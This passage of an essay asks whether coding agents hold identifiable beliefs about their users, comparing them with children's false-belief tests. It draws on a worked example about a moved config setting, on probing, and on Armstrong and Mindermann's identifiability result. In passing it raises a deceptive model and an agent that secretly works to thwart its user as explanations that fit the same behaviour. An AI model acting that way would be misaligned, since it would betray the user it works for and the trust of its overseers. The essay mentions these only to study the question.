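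*The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* illustrates the idea with someone who picks up a key and walks towards a closed door. We would naturally say that she intends to unlock it, but Povinelli and Derek Penn argue that knowing what people usually do with keys and doors could produce the same expectation. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman have made a similar argument, though Perner's own theory of metarepresentation gives the false-belief test much of its weight.

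Children see plenty of behaviour they can learn from. Ruffman's team put head cameras on children aged 6 to 25 months and counted 146.5 repeated actions an hour, such as someone drinking from a cup. In *In defence of Ruffman et al. (2023) and minimalism*, Ruffman and Kong (2026) estimate that a baby sees more than 560,000 in the first year. This makes it plausible that babies learn to predict routine actions. It is much weaker evidence that they could learn to pass false-belief tests the same way, because people often drink from cups but seldom go to the wrong box for a marble that somebody has moved.

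The main reply to Povinelli is that simple rules can't cover the range of situations in which people predict one another successfully. Suppose Anne phones Sally to say that the marble is now in the box. Sally last saw it in the basket, so the rule needs an exception for what people have heard. If Sally knows Anne is a liar, the rule needs another exception. Povinelli can always add one, but only after seeing the case, whereas an observer who thinks about Sally's belief can handle a new case the first time it comes up. Like Bennett's argument from simplicity, this is a reason to prefer the belief explanation, but it doesn't prove that the rule explanation is false.

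Experimenters can at least make sure that a familiar cue isn't enough to pass. The study *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* gave children two informants, one behind a transparent screen and one behind an opaque screen, and asked which would tell them where a reward was.

At first, a child could succeed just by learning which screen went with success. The experimenters then changed the set-up so that this cue conflicted with the right choice, and only a child who considered which informant had seen the hiding would choose well. According to the same study, children move from simple associations to explicit reasoning between the ages of four and eight. The apes that Kano's team tested with an unfamiliar barrier faced a similar problem, because they had never watched anybody search from behind it.

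Povinelli's answer to both experiments is that the child or ape could learn from its own experience that a screen blocks the view, and then apply a rule it already had about what people do when something blocks their view. The experiments show that the child or ape keeps track of what others can see, which is more than reacting to a familiar object, but they don't show that it thinks of anyone as holding a belief.

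### The rules in Mia's case

A coding agent could follow any of these rules when a researcher asks which file Mia will open. An agent that gives reality-based answers looks for the file the program loads and wrongly says settings.toml. The same habit leads it to edit the right file when Mia asks for 60 seconds.

An agent using the access rule would look through the git history and find that Omar moved the setting after Mia's last change. It would infer that Mia doesn't know about the move because she didn't see it, and that she will therefore open the wrong file. Because only two files contain a timeout, the agent would correctly answer config.py. It might also tell her that the setting has moved.

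Suppose Mia watches Omar's session and asks the agent her question before she leaves. Her access is unbroken, and the agent correctly expects her to open settings.toml. But if she reads and approves the change, goes away for a week and then comes back, the access rule gives the wrong answer. The agent treats her return as a new situation, expects her to open config.py, and tells her about a move she approved herself. An agent could easily make this error, because the git history records who made a change but usually not who read it.

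The counterpart of Povinelli's rule is "users expect the code to be as it was when they last saw it". An agent that follows it gets all three cases right if it can find out what Mia has read. When Mia writes her request, she names config.py herself, so the agent can use an even simpler rule and predict that she will open the file named in her message.

Both of these rules fail if Omar has left Mia a note about the move and she has replied to it. She last saw the timeout in config.py and may still type the old name out of habit, but she no longer believes the setting is there. An agent that attributes beliefs could work this out from her reply, but so could an agent with one more rule about replies.

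## The view that an agent has no identifiable beliefs to test

Fabricius and Rakoczy disagree about what a four-year-old understands, but both assume that there is a fact about it and that a good enough experiment will uncover it. Sceptics about coding agents reject this assumption, which was the fourth premise of the argument that passing a false-belief test shows an understanding of belief. They think that several accounts of what the agent believes about its user fit its behaviour equally well, and that it isn't clear what would hold those beliefs. Their view doesn't require the agent to follow the access rule or any other shortcut.

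### What experimenters take for granted about a child

When a child in the Sally-Anne test points to the basket, the experimenter relies on ordinary facts that are rarely written down to interpret the answer. The child who answers is the same one who watched Anne move the marble a minute earlier. The experimenter staged the scene and so knows what the child saw. The child wants things, such as to be right or to please an adult, that make a sincere answer likely. Children's answers are also reasonably consistent across versions of the test.

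With a coding agent, the first difficulty is the evidence it receives. A researcher can print every word of the agent's context, so in that respect she knows more about its history than about any child's. But a child sees the marble in the box and, as a separate event, sees Sally leave the room, whereas the agent receives the contents of settings.toml, a git record with Omar's name in it and Mia's message as one sequence of text. The scaffold labels which parts came from the user and which from a tool, but no label shows what Mia has read or which of her beliefs are correct. When she mentions config.py, her words are evidence about both the code and her.

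An agent's wants are also a problem, because an experimenter can't rely on them to encourage sincere answers. An experimenter who doubts an adult's sincerity can pay for accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* why this fails for language models. Under one payment scheme, a person who gives a claim probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents from saying so and only 70 cents from claiming certainty, so they have a financial reason to answer honestly. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

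A researcher also can't assume that a model's answers to different questions come from the same reasoning. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that tests built for people rest on this assumption. We expect a person who predicts what Sally will do to use that prediction when dealing with her, but language models often fail to use their predictions in this way.

An experiment with six models and 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, shows how much a model's answers can depend on the request. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) first made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, they asked it to argue for one side, or to help a user who already leaned one way. When asked to argue, all six models made a strong case for either side. When asked for help with public policy, three mostly followed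 the user, Grok 4.6 pushed the side it had chosen, and the other two gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. Children's answers also shift with the wording, as the trouble over the word "first" showed, but a researcher who asked these models only one kind of question could have badly misjudged how they would answer another.

### Where the belief would be

Suppose a researcher concludes that the agent believes Mia is mistaken. That belief can't be in the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, because they are the same for every user and don't change during a session. The weights may contain general knowledge about mistaken users, but they contain nothing about the request Mia made this morning.

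Philosophers who have asked which entity would hold the beliefs tend to prefer one tied to a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", which are tied to a conversation thread rather than to a model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider the strongest candidate to be what they call the virtual instance, which is one model running one conversation, regardless of where the computers are. They also consider the characters that models play to be serious candidates.

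If the user switches models halfway through a conversation, the thread and the virtual instance no longer coincide. The new model receives the transcript, but it can't use its predecessor's internal states and has to build its own. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with a rhyme. Asked to follow a line ending in "grab it", Claude had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it began the next line. A different model that took over after two words might well end the line with "habit" instead. Similarly, one model might have worked out that Mia was wrong about the file without writing this down, and its replacement would have to work it out again or miss it. Something similar could happen without a switch, when the scaffold replaces a long conversation with a summary.

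Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through the conversation. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a new doctor each time. The doctors pass on full transcripts, but this doesn't make them one person. Keeling and Street (2026) set out this argument in *What's it like to be a chat?* and reject it. They reply that two copies of a model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions, which is a fair answer as long as the model stays the same.

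They propose that the believer is a character that the user and the model create together as each predicts the other. This proposal fits a companion chatbot better than a coding agent, which may take hundreds of steps without a message from the user. It would also mean that the agent's belief that Mia is wrong is realised partly in Mia's own brain.

Beckmann and Butlin have firmer evidence for taking characters seriously. They cite work by Lampinen and colleagues on a direction in a model's activations that encodes whether the model represents a claim as true. The value along that direction depends on the character the model is playing. A researcher who found a belief inside the model might therefore have found the belief of whichever character the prompt had evoked, such as the helpful assistant.

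Two more candidates, the memory file and the scaffold, are specific to agents. A memory file could contain the line "Mia keeps the timeout in config.py". The line would persist between sessions, but it would have no effect until a model read it, and it could as easily be an outdated note about the project as a record of what Mia thinks. If the scaffold added a warning whenever a user named a file that a colleague had changed, the agent would correct Mia more often even though the model's weights were unchanged.

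This objection need not stop a researcher who mainly wants to predict what an agent will do. She can stipulate that she is testing one model with one scaffold and one set of stored files, from the start of a session to its end. The result then applies to that combination, and a pass is little evidence about the same model in another scaffold. She can't ask the test question in one session and the control question in another with a different memory file, then treat the answers as coming from one subject, as she could with a child.

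### Two explanations of one request

Even if we settle who holds the belief, the problem Bennett raised about Sarah remains, because what someone does depends on what they want as well as what they believe. Both the agent interpreting Mia and the researcher interpreting the agent face this problem.

Mia may have asked for the change in config.py because she thinks the program still reads that file. Or she may know about the move, plan to change settings.toml herself, and want the old file to match because some colleagues still look there. We would expect her to write this request in either case. She would be less likely to write it if she knew about the move, wanted only the longer wait, and typed the old name out of habit.

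Let b be her belief, g her goal and u her request. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each pair after the agent reads the request:

P(b, g | u) = P(u | b, g) × P(b, g) / P(u)

The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Mia's belief and goal | Probability before the request | Chance that she would write it | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the program reads config.py, wants a longer wait | 30% | 80% | 63% |
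| Knows of the move, wants the old file kept in step | 10% | 80% | 21% |
| Knows of the move, wants only a longer wait | 60% | 10% | 16% |

The first row gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the other rows give 0.08 and 0.06. The total is 0.38, so the probability of the first pair is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. The request has made the third pair much less likely, but the first pair is still three times as likely as the second, as it was before Mia wrote anything. An agent that started with 10% for the first pair and 30% for the second would finish with 21% and 63%, and would conclude from the same request that Mia probably knows what she is doing.

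When two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the evidence can't show which is true, and more of the same evidence doesn't help. If Mia sent ten requests of this kind and both pairs gave each of them an 80% chance, the ratio would still be three to one. Evidence of a different kind can change the ratio a great deal. Suppose she adds that the program keeps timing out, and that she would add this half the time if she were mistaken but only 5% of the time if she just wanted the files to match. The ratio then rises to thirty to one. So Mia's belief is not identifiable from her request alone, but it may be identifiable from her request together with a complaint, a git record or her answer to a question.

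### Obedience

If the agent edits config.py without mentioning the move, it may have no user model, or it may have represented Mia's mistake and followed her wording anyway. If both kinds of agent would make the literal edit 95% of the time, seeing the edit doesn't change the odds between them. The edit is evidence only against the hypothesis that the agent both models Mia and tries to get her what she wants.

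This makes obedience a confound, because it can produce the same result as lacking the ability being tested. Obedience is a likely confound because developers train these models to follow instructions and often add standing instructions to change only what the user asked for. It may explain why the agent renumbered the weekdays even though its written reasoning included the reason not to.

In a related study, Pradhan and colleagues found that Ministral 14B's advice followed the user's political lean almost perfectly, so it gave no sign of the model's own side. Yet a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations, recovered the side Ministral had picked when forced to choose with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B looked almost identical when they advised users on policy, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong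 position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%.

The experiment shows that compliant output can hide a representation, and that models can produce similar output while differing in the property a researcher wants to measure. It doesn't show that obedient coding agents understand their users without showing it, because it examined the models' own positions on contested questions, not their beliefs about what a user believed.

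### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

One could observe the agent in many more situations and then choose the simplest explanation, as Bennett proposed for chimpanzees. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a result that presents an obstacle to this method. The paper considers a machine that tries to infer what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any observer and any subject.

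They describe the subject with two hidden parts. A reward function R scores every action in every situation, and so represents what the subject wants. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which fixes what the subject does in each situation:

π = p(R)

The observer sees only the subject's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann first show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. They assume the observer knows the entire policy, including what the subject would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation can't help.

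The surprising part is that simplicity doesn't help either. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and construct three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be. Applied to a coding agent, they come out like this:

- The agent wants nothing and just has a fixed disposition to make the edits it makes.
- The agent wants to make exactly those edits, each for its own sake, and does so.
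- The agent wants to avoid exactly those edits, and its planner always picks the worst available action.

Once the policy is written down, each of these absurd explanations takes only a few more lines. A sensible explanation of a person takes many more, because it has to specify that person's particular errors. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation will usually be longer than the absurd ones.

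Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that predicts the same behavior. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. An agent that tries to help Mia behaves identically to one that tries to thwart her but always plans for the opposite of its goal, and the two explanations are about equally long.

The result concerns wants, but it extends easily to beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs among the things that make people plan badly, and treating a belief as a third hidden part gives the observer more to adjust. The result depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived one. It rules out inference from behaviour and simplicity alone, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a few well-chosen assumptions about the planner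 or the reward function could be enough to recover the rest.

Researchers studying a coding agent seriously worry about two ordinary explanations of its behavior, that it has no user model or that it has one and is obedient, and not that it is a perfectly incompetent saboteur. They cannot reliably choose between the two ordinary explanations through a general preference for simplicity.

### Children have hidden beliefs too

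If the argument works, it seems to apply to children too. A child who points to the basket might believe that Sally is mistaken and want to answer correctly, or might believe that Sally knows everything and want to annoy the experimenter. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the general point. People constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and these judgements often agree. Since observation can't supply them, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation.

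This reply shows that the mathematics does not apply only to machines. But the sceptic still has reason to doubt that the assumptions we use for children are equally safe for agents. We were all children once, and a four-year-old has a brain, a body and a family much like ours, which supports the assumption that a child would rather be right than wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein note that language models share neither our evolutionary history nor the architecture of our brains. An agent's developers decide in training whether it would rather give Mia her 60 seconds than follow her wording, and they may decide differently from one model to the next.

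### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account of belief avoids any appeal to hidden facts. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs, even if it contains no inner sentence such as "Mia is mistaken".

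Keeling and Street defend attributing beliefs to chatbot characters by comparing a character to a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small shape that travels across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but anyone who wants to predict the grid efficiently will talk about them. Dennett calls such things "real patterns".

The stance is useful for coding agents in two ways. First, it treats whatever combination of model, scaffold and files turns out to be predictable in this way as the holder of the belief. Second, it assumes rationality, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, and this rules out interpreting the agent as an incompetent saboteur.

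Attributing a belief requires a pattern of behavior, though, and one edit to config.py isn't a pattern. If the agent warns Mia, doesn't warn Omar, expects Mia to open the old file and stops expecting it after she reads the commit, then the description "it thinks she thinks the timeout is in config.py" is justified. If the agent obeys the wording in every situation and never reveals anything about Mia in its answers, that description adds nothing to "it does what the message says". On Dennett's view, there would be no further fact about whether such an agent had a user model. Philosophers who take beliefs to be internal representations would disagree and want to look inside the agent.

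### Criteria for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein take this second route. They propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model ought to know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases the claim.
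- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading beliefs about cities also works for numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

Their earlier work shows why accuracy isn't enough. Other researchers had trained probes that could tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

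The criteria concern what the model itself takes to be true, so a researcher would have to adapt them to what the model takes Mia to believe. Accuracy would then mean that the model's representation of her beliefs matches them where the researcher knows what they are, including where she is wrong. Coherence would mean that an agent that represents her as thinking the timeout is in config.py doesn't also represent her as thinking it is only in settings.toml. The adapted criteria give the sceptic's opponents something definite to look for, which an agent could fail to show, and that is much better than arguing over the word "belief".

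The fourth criterion, use, is still hard to test in an obedient agent. To test use, a researcher alters the representation and checks whether the output changes. But output depends on more than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief very differently. An agent that always follows the wording of a request will edit config.py however the researcher alters its representation of Mia. A fair test needs a task that gives the agent some reason to act on what Mia believes. The criteria also don't specify how stable a belief must be over time, which matters more for an agent that works for hours than for a model answering one question.

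### Running the same agent twice

A child can take a false-belief test for the first time only once. A language model starts each new conversation from the same state, with no memory of the last, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as an advantage. For a coding agent, the researcher must also restore its files. She can then give it the same folder and request twice, changing only whether Mia approved Omar's move. Because a model's output is partly random, she can run each version a hundred times and compare how often each response occurs.

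She can also change what the agent must do to obey. One literal edit could not distinguish the two explanations, but they predict different behavior if the standing instructions tell the agent to raise any misunderstanding before it edits. An agent that had represented Mia's mistake and kept quiet now has a reason to mention it. An agent without a user model has nothing about Mia to mention, although it may still report that the files conflict.

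This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an agent's beliefs about its user are untestable in principle. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who already assume the observer knows every fact about behaviour. Altering the model's activations during a run goes beyond that assumption, because two models could behave identically but work differently inside. Pradhan and colleagues could try this on three of the six models in their study, and in two of them, pushing the activations against the model's own position reversed its advice. They could reach the other three only through the developers' interfaces, so they couldn't alter the activations. Many people's coding agents run on models of that kind.

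### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a theorem that counts against the view that an agent has no identifiable beliefs. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices alone. The model is an estimate of how likely each outcome is after each action in each situation.

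The method relies on either-or goals, which an agent can meet in two ways. Suppose a command succeeds with probability P, which the observer wants to infer from the agent's choices. The agent can start with action A, after which the command must succeed at most k times in n attempts, or with action B, after which it must succeed more than k times. A competent agent starts with whichever action is more likely to meet the goal. It chooses B when k is low and switches to A as the observer raises k. With 100 attempts and a true P of 0.7, the switch comes at around k = 70, so the observer can estimate P from the switching point.

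Real agents make mistakes, so the estimate P̂ has an error. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on goals of up to n steps, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075, and it shrinks as the goals get longer. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

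The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and never acts at random, but neither is true of a coding agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its result has a larger error and requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also notes that an agent with a limited view can achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

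The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions, even though Armstrong and Mindermann say that behaviour can't reveal what is inside an agent and Richens and colleagues say that it can. Richens and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent is good at pursuing it, which removes most of the freedom that Armstrong and Mindermann's result relies on. Richens and colleagues' theorem therefore refutes the claim that behaviour never identifies anything internal, but it doesn't settle whether a literal edit came from obedience, because in that case the researcher doesn't know the agent's goal.

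Richens and colleagues also specify that their method recovers the true behaviour of the environment, as far as the agent's competence reflects it, rather than the agent's own picture of the world. To recover that picture, an observer has to assume that the agent has one and acts on it fairly consistently. The theorem also does not show how the agent uses the information. Their experiments used a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions, which is very different from a codebase that colleagues work on together.

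Even in the best case, such a model would include Mia as part of the environment. A sufficiently general agent would contain a good estimate of how likely she is to open config.py next. It could reach that estimate by representing what she believes, or by using Povinelli's kind of rule about what users last saw.

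## How much of the result comes from language

Most false-belief tests are verbal. A child hears a story and answers a question about it, while a language model reads the story and writes its answer. Some of the result must therefore come from skill with language. A child may fail because the question is confusing, even though she understands that Sally is mistaken. The concern with a model is that it may pass without representing anything about Sally, because it has learned from millions of sentences about people looking for things.

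### Better language, better scores

Milligan, Astington and Dack (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, pooled 104 studies with 8,891 children under seven. The correlation between language ability and false-belief scores was 0.43, so differences in language accounted for about 18% of the differences in scores. The correlation was weaker, but remained, after they controlled for age. Early language also predicted later false-belief scores better than early false-belief scores predicted later language, which suggests that language helps children pass.

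The strength of the link depends a lot on what counts as language. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025) reports that the share in the same meta-analysis was 12% for the words a child understands, 27% for general language and 29% for syntax. The share was highest, at 44%, in a smaller group of studies that tested whether children could remember one particular kind of sentence.

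In "Miriam said that she baked the bread", linguists call the part after "said" a complement. The whole sentence can be true even if Miriam baked nothing, whereas "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" is true only if she did bake it. Verbs of saying and thinking take complements like this, so "she thinks that the marble is in the basket" can accurately describe a false belief.

Jill de Villiers has argued that children get the means to represent false beliefs from complements, such as the clause "that the marble is in the basket" in "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket." A picture of a marble in a basket can't represent Sally's false belief, because nothing in the picture marks it as her view or as wrong. A word like "deluded" can't either, because it leaves out what she believes and so can't be used to predict where she will go.

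In the usual test of complements, a child hears that a woman said she found her slipper, but it was really a mouse. The experimenter asks what the woman *said* she found. Three-year-olds consistently answer "mouse", although the sentence contains the answer and the question isn't about what the woman thought. De Villiers hypothesizes that children first learn the complement structure from talk about what people said, which anyone can check, and then use it for what people think.

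"Mouse" looks very much like a reality-based answer, so scores on the complement test and the false-belief test may correlate because a child has to set aside the facts in both. This would inflate the 44%. Researchers have tried to avoid this by never telling the child what was really true. Complement scores still predicted false-belief scores in an English study of 45 children, but not in a Dutch study.

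De Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 preschoolers in Texas and Florida, nearly all from low-income families, at the start and end of a school year. At the start, complements, vocabulary and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an obvious response) all contributed to false-belief scores. By the spring, complements made the main direct contribution. The study is much larger than most in this area, but it can't show causation on its own. In an experiment that comes closer to showing causation, researchers trained Mandarin-speaking children on complements using verbs of communication, and the children's false-belief scores improved.

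The case for complements is weaker in some other languages. Farrar and colleagues found 18 studies that had measured both complements and general language, and ten of them favoured general language as the better explanation. Six of those ten involved Cantonese or Korean, in which a verb can itself mark a belief as false. In Bulgaria, *Language and "Theory of Mind" development of bilingual and monolingual children* (2025) found that complements did not significantly improve the prediction of false-belief scores, while evidentials did. Evidentials are grammatical markers of how the speaker knows something, such as by seeing it or hearing about it. Several kinds of grammar may help children understand false beliefs, as long as they make a child pay attention to who knows what.

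### Deaf children who learned to sign late

In hearing children, language develops alongside nearly every other ability, so its effect is hard to isolate. Deaf children make a better comparison. A deaf child born to deaf parents usually sees fluent signing from birth, while one born to hearing parents may have very little conversation for years despite normal intelligence.

*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews this research. In one of the main studies, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave three false-belief tests to 34 late signers, whose average age was over nine. The late signers passed an average of 1.44 tests, compared with 2.73 for eleven deaf children who had another deaf signer at home and 2.52 for hearing four-year-olds. Teachers rated the late signers' current language about as highly as that of the other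 deaf children, so difficulty following the stories seems unlikely to explain their lower scores, though a teacher's five-point rating is a crude measure.

Evidence from Nicaragua makes it even less likely that people who learn language late fail false-belief tests because they misunderstand the question. Deaf children at boarding schools there invented a sign language within the last few decades, and people joined the signing community at very different ages. Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl showed 22 signers cartoons and asked them to point to the picture that belonged in a character's thought bubble. In one cartoon, a boy who is fishing has hooked an old boot but thinks it is a fish. All the signers got the true-belief controls right. Ten of the eleven who had learned to sign before age ten passed the false-belief cartoons, compared with four of the eleven who had learned after twelve. The test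 uses so few words that people are unlikely to fail it by misunderstanding the question, so missing out on language early seems to affect the ability to reason about false beliefs.

Conversation may matter more than grammar. In Estonia, Meristo's team compared deaf children who had signed fluently with deaf parents from birth. Those at schools that taught in both sign and speech averaged 6.59 out of 8 on a set of theory-of-mind tests, the same as hearing children. Those at schools that taught only through speech averaged 4.46. The groups were small (11 and 13 children), but the gap counts against the view that acquiring complements is enough, because both groups had a full language at home.

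*Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* (2016) argues instead that conversation helps children use concepts of mental states they already have, rather than creating those concepts. On this view, a deaf child who learned to sign late has the concept of belief but little practice in noticing and recalling what other people believe. Low scores could come from lacking either the concept or the practice, so the studies of deaf children give stronger evidence that language experience matters than of what it provides.

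### Bloom and German's two reasons

Results like these support Bloom and German's case for abandoning the false-belief test as the measure of theory of mind. They argued that passing takes abilities other than theory of mind, and that a person can have a theory of mind without being able to reason about false beliefs.

False-belief scores are linked to self-control as well as language. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. They found a moderate link between false-belief scores and executive function, the set of skills that includes inhibitory control and working memory. The link was similar in children from different cultures.

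A child also has to work out why the experimenter is asking. The adult who has just told the story obviously knows where Maxi's chocolate is, so a three-year-old may take the question as a check on whether they noticed the move. To avoid this, Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task*, had a small humanoid robot ask the question. They introduced it as slow and ignorant but keen to learn, and made the child its teacher. Of 62 three-year-olds, significantly more passed with the robot than with a human adult. The wording of the story and question stayed the same, so some three-year-olds seem to fail because they misunderstand why they are being asked. But a robot is also more interesting than an adult, so the children may just have paid closer attention.

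The second reason is that an agent can fail a false-belief test and still model its user in other ways. Toddlers grasp at around 18 months that two people can want different things, and in their second year they will show someone the toys that person has not yet seen. It would be strange to say they have no theory of mind because they can't yet predict where Sally will look. Similarly, a coding agent that keeps good track of Mia's goals, and of which parts of the program she has never opened, has a useful user model even if it can't represent her as being wrong.

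### Tests without words

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) reported that babies have the concept of belief, which they shouldn't if children get it from language. In their experiment, 15-month-olds watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes, and then saw the toy move to the other box without her knowledge. Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect. These babies looked longer when the woman reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it.

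In *Early False-Belief Understanding*, Scott and Baillargeon (2017) conclude from this and later experiments that children understand false beliefs in their first year or so, and that the traditional tests fail to detect it. If they are right, this understanding would not come from language, though the language demands of the tests would keep young children from showing it.

Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) recorded where two-year-olds looked before a person acted. A woman watches a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. While she is turned away, the puppet takes the ball away. A light and a chime then signal that she is about to reach through one of two windows. Because the ball is gone, children can't succeed by looking at where it really is. In one version she should reach for the box that held the ball first, and in the other for the box that held it last,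 so a child who always looked at the last one would be right only half the time. The team tested 36 children and could use the data from 20, most of whom looked to the correct window.

*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the experiment with 160 children of the same age, with help from two of the original researchers. It excluded 70 of them, mainly because they looked away at important moments. In the last warm-up trial, the woman knew where the ball was, and the children only had to expect her to reach for it, but just 49 of the remaining 90 looked to the correct side. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side when she was mistaken about where the ball was.

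The warm-up result is more damaging, because children who don't predict what a well-informed person will do can't show whether they take a false belief into account. Kampis and colleagues therefore conclude only that an important piece of evidence for early understanding has been lost, and they draw no conclusion about what infants understand. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports similar trouble. It found the effect in 115 adults but not in samples of 48 and 78 young children, and in every group a large share of people did not anticipate correctly in the warm-up.

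The biggest study of this kind is ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories, with Baillargeon among its members. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) started with an easier question than false belief, which was whether people look ahead differently depending on whether someone knows where an object is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. In pilot studies the toddlers had looked ahead to where a person was going, so this method seems to have avoided the worst problem of the earlier one. The team leaves open whether toddlers lack the understanding or just failed to show it.

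Older children don't do well on looking tests either. In *Testing the stability of theory of mind* (2020), 45 four- and five-year-olds performed at chance, and their results were unrelated to their verbal ability. Many children pass the spoken test at that age, so the looking test probably missed something they could do.

One result from a wordless test does suggest that the ability comes from language. Meristo's team showed toddlers a cartoon in which a cat loses track of a mouse that changes its hiding place. All ten hearing toddlers looked first to the exit near where the cat had last seen the mouse, and none of the ten with hearing loss did, although the two groups did equally well when the cat's belief was true. If this held up in a large sample, it would be some of the best evidence that early conversation builds the ability. But a ten-to-none split is suspiciously clean for a kind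 of test that has replicated so poorly, and Meristo and Surian warn about the failed replications.

Language can still affect the result of a false-belief test when children don't have to answer questions. In the looking test of *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* (2015), three-year-olds only had to listen to a story. When the wording was ambiguous, they looked equally at the object's original container and its current one. Those with the weakest verbal skills looked about twice as long at the current one.

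### Language models and 192 short stories

Testing a language model is the reverse experiment, because the model is trained on a huge amount of text and, in the simplest case, nothing else. If such a model passes a false-belief test, the statistics of text are enough to produce the right answers.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran this experiment on 41 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In one of their stories, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

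log odds = ln P(garage) − ln P(fridge)

A positive number means that the model favours the garage, which is right if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

There were 12 stories, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. The versions varied whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence used "thinks" or "looks for", which place was mentioned first and which was mentioned most recently. Every passage named each place twice. A model that always picked the last place mentioned, or always picked the object's real location, would score 50%. A model using the access rule could still pass, since the character is there to watch the move in the true-belief versions.

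In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably with what the character had seen, always in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people, who had each read one passage. What the character had seen still helped to predict people's answers after accounting for any model's probabilities. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics can produce some sensitivity to what people know, but that human performance may depend on something more.

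This is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion but weak evidence for the second. The main set of models went up to 32 billion weights. Seven larger ones, with up to 72 billion, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. All of these models are small and far from the strongest of 2026, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The strongest models would probably do much better, but they would be a poor test of what text alone can teach, because their developers give them a lot of further training and publish little about it.

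### The word "thinks"

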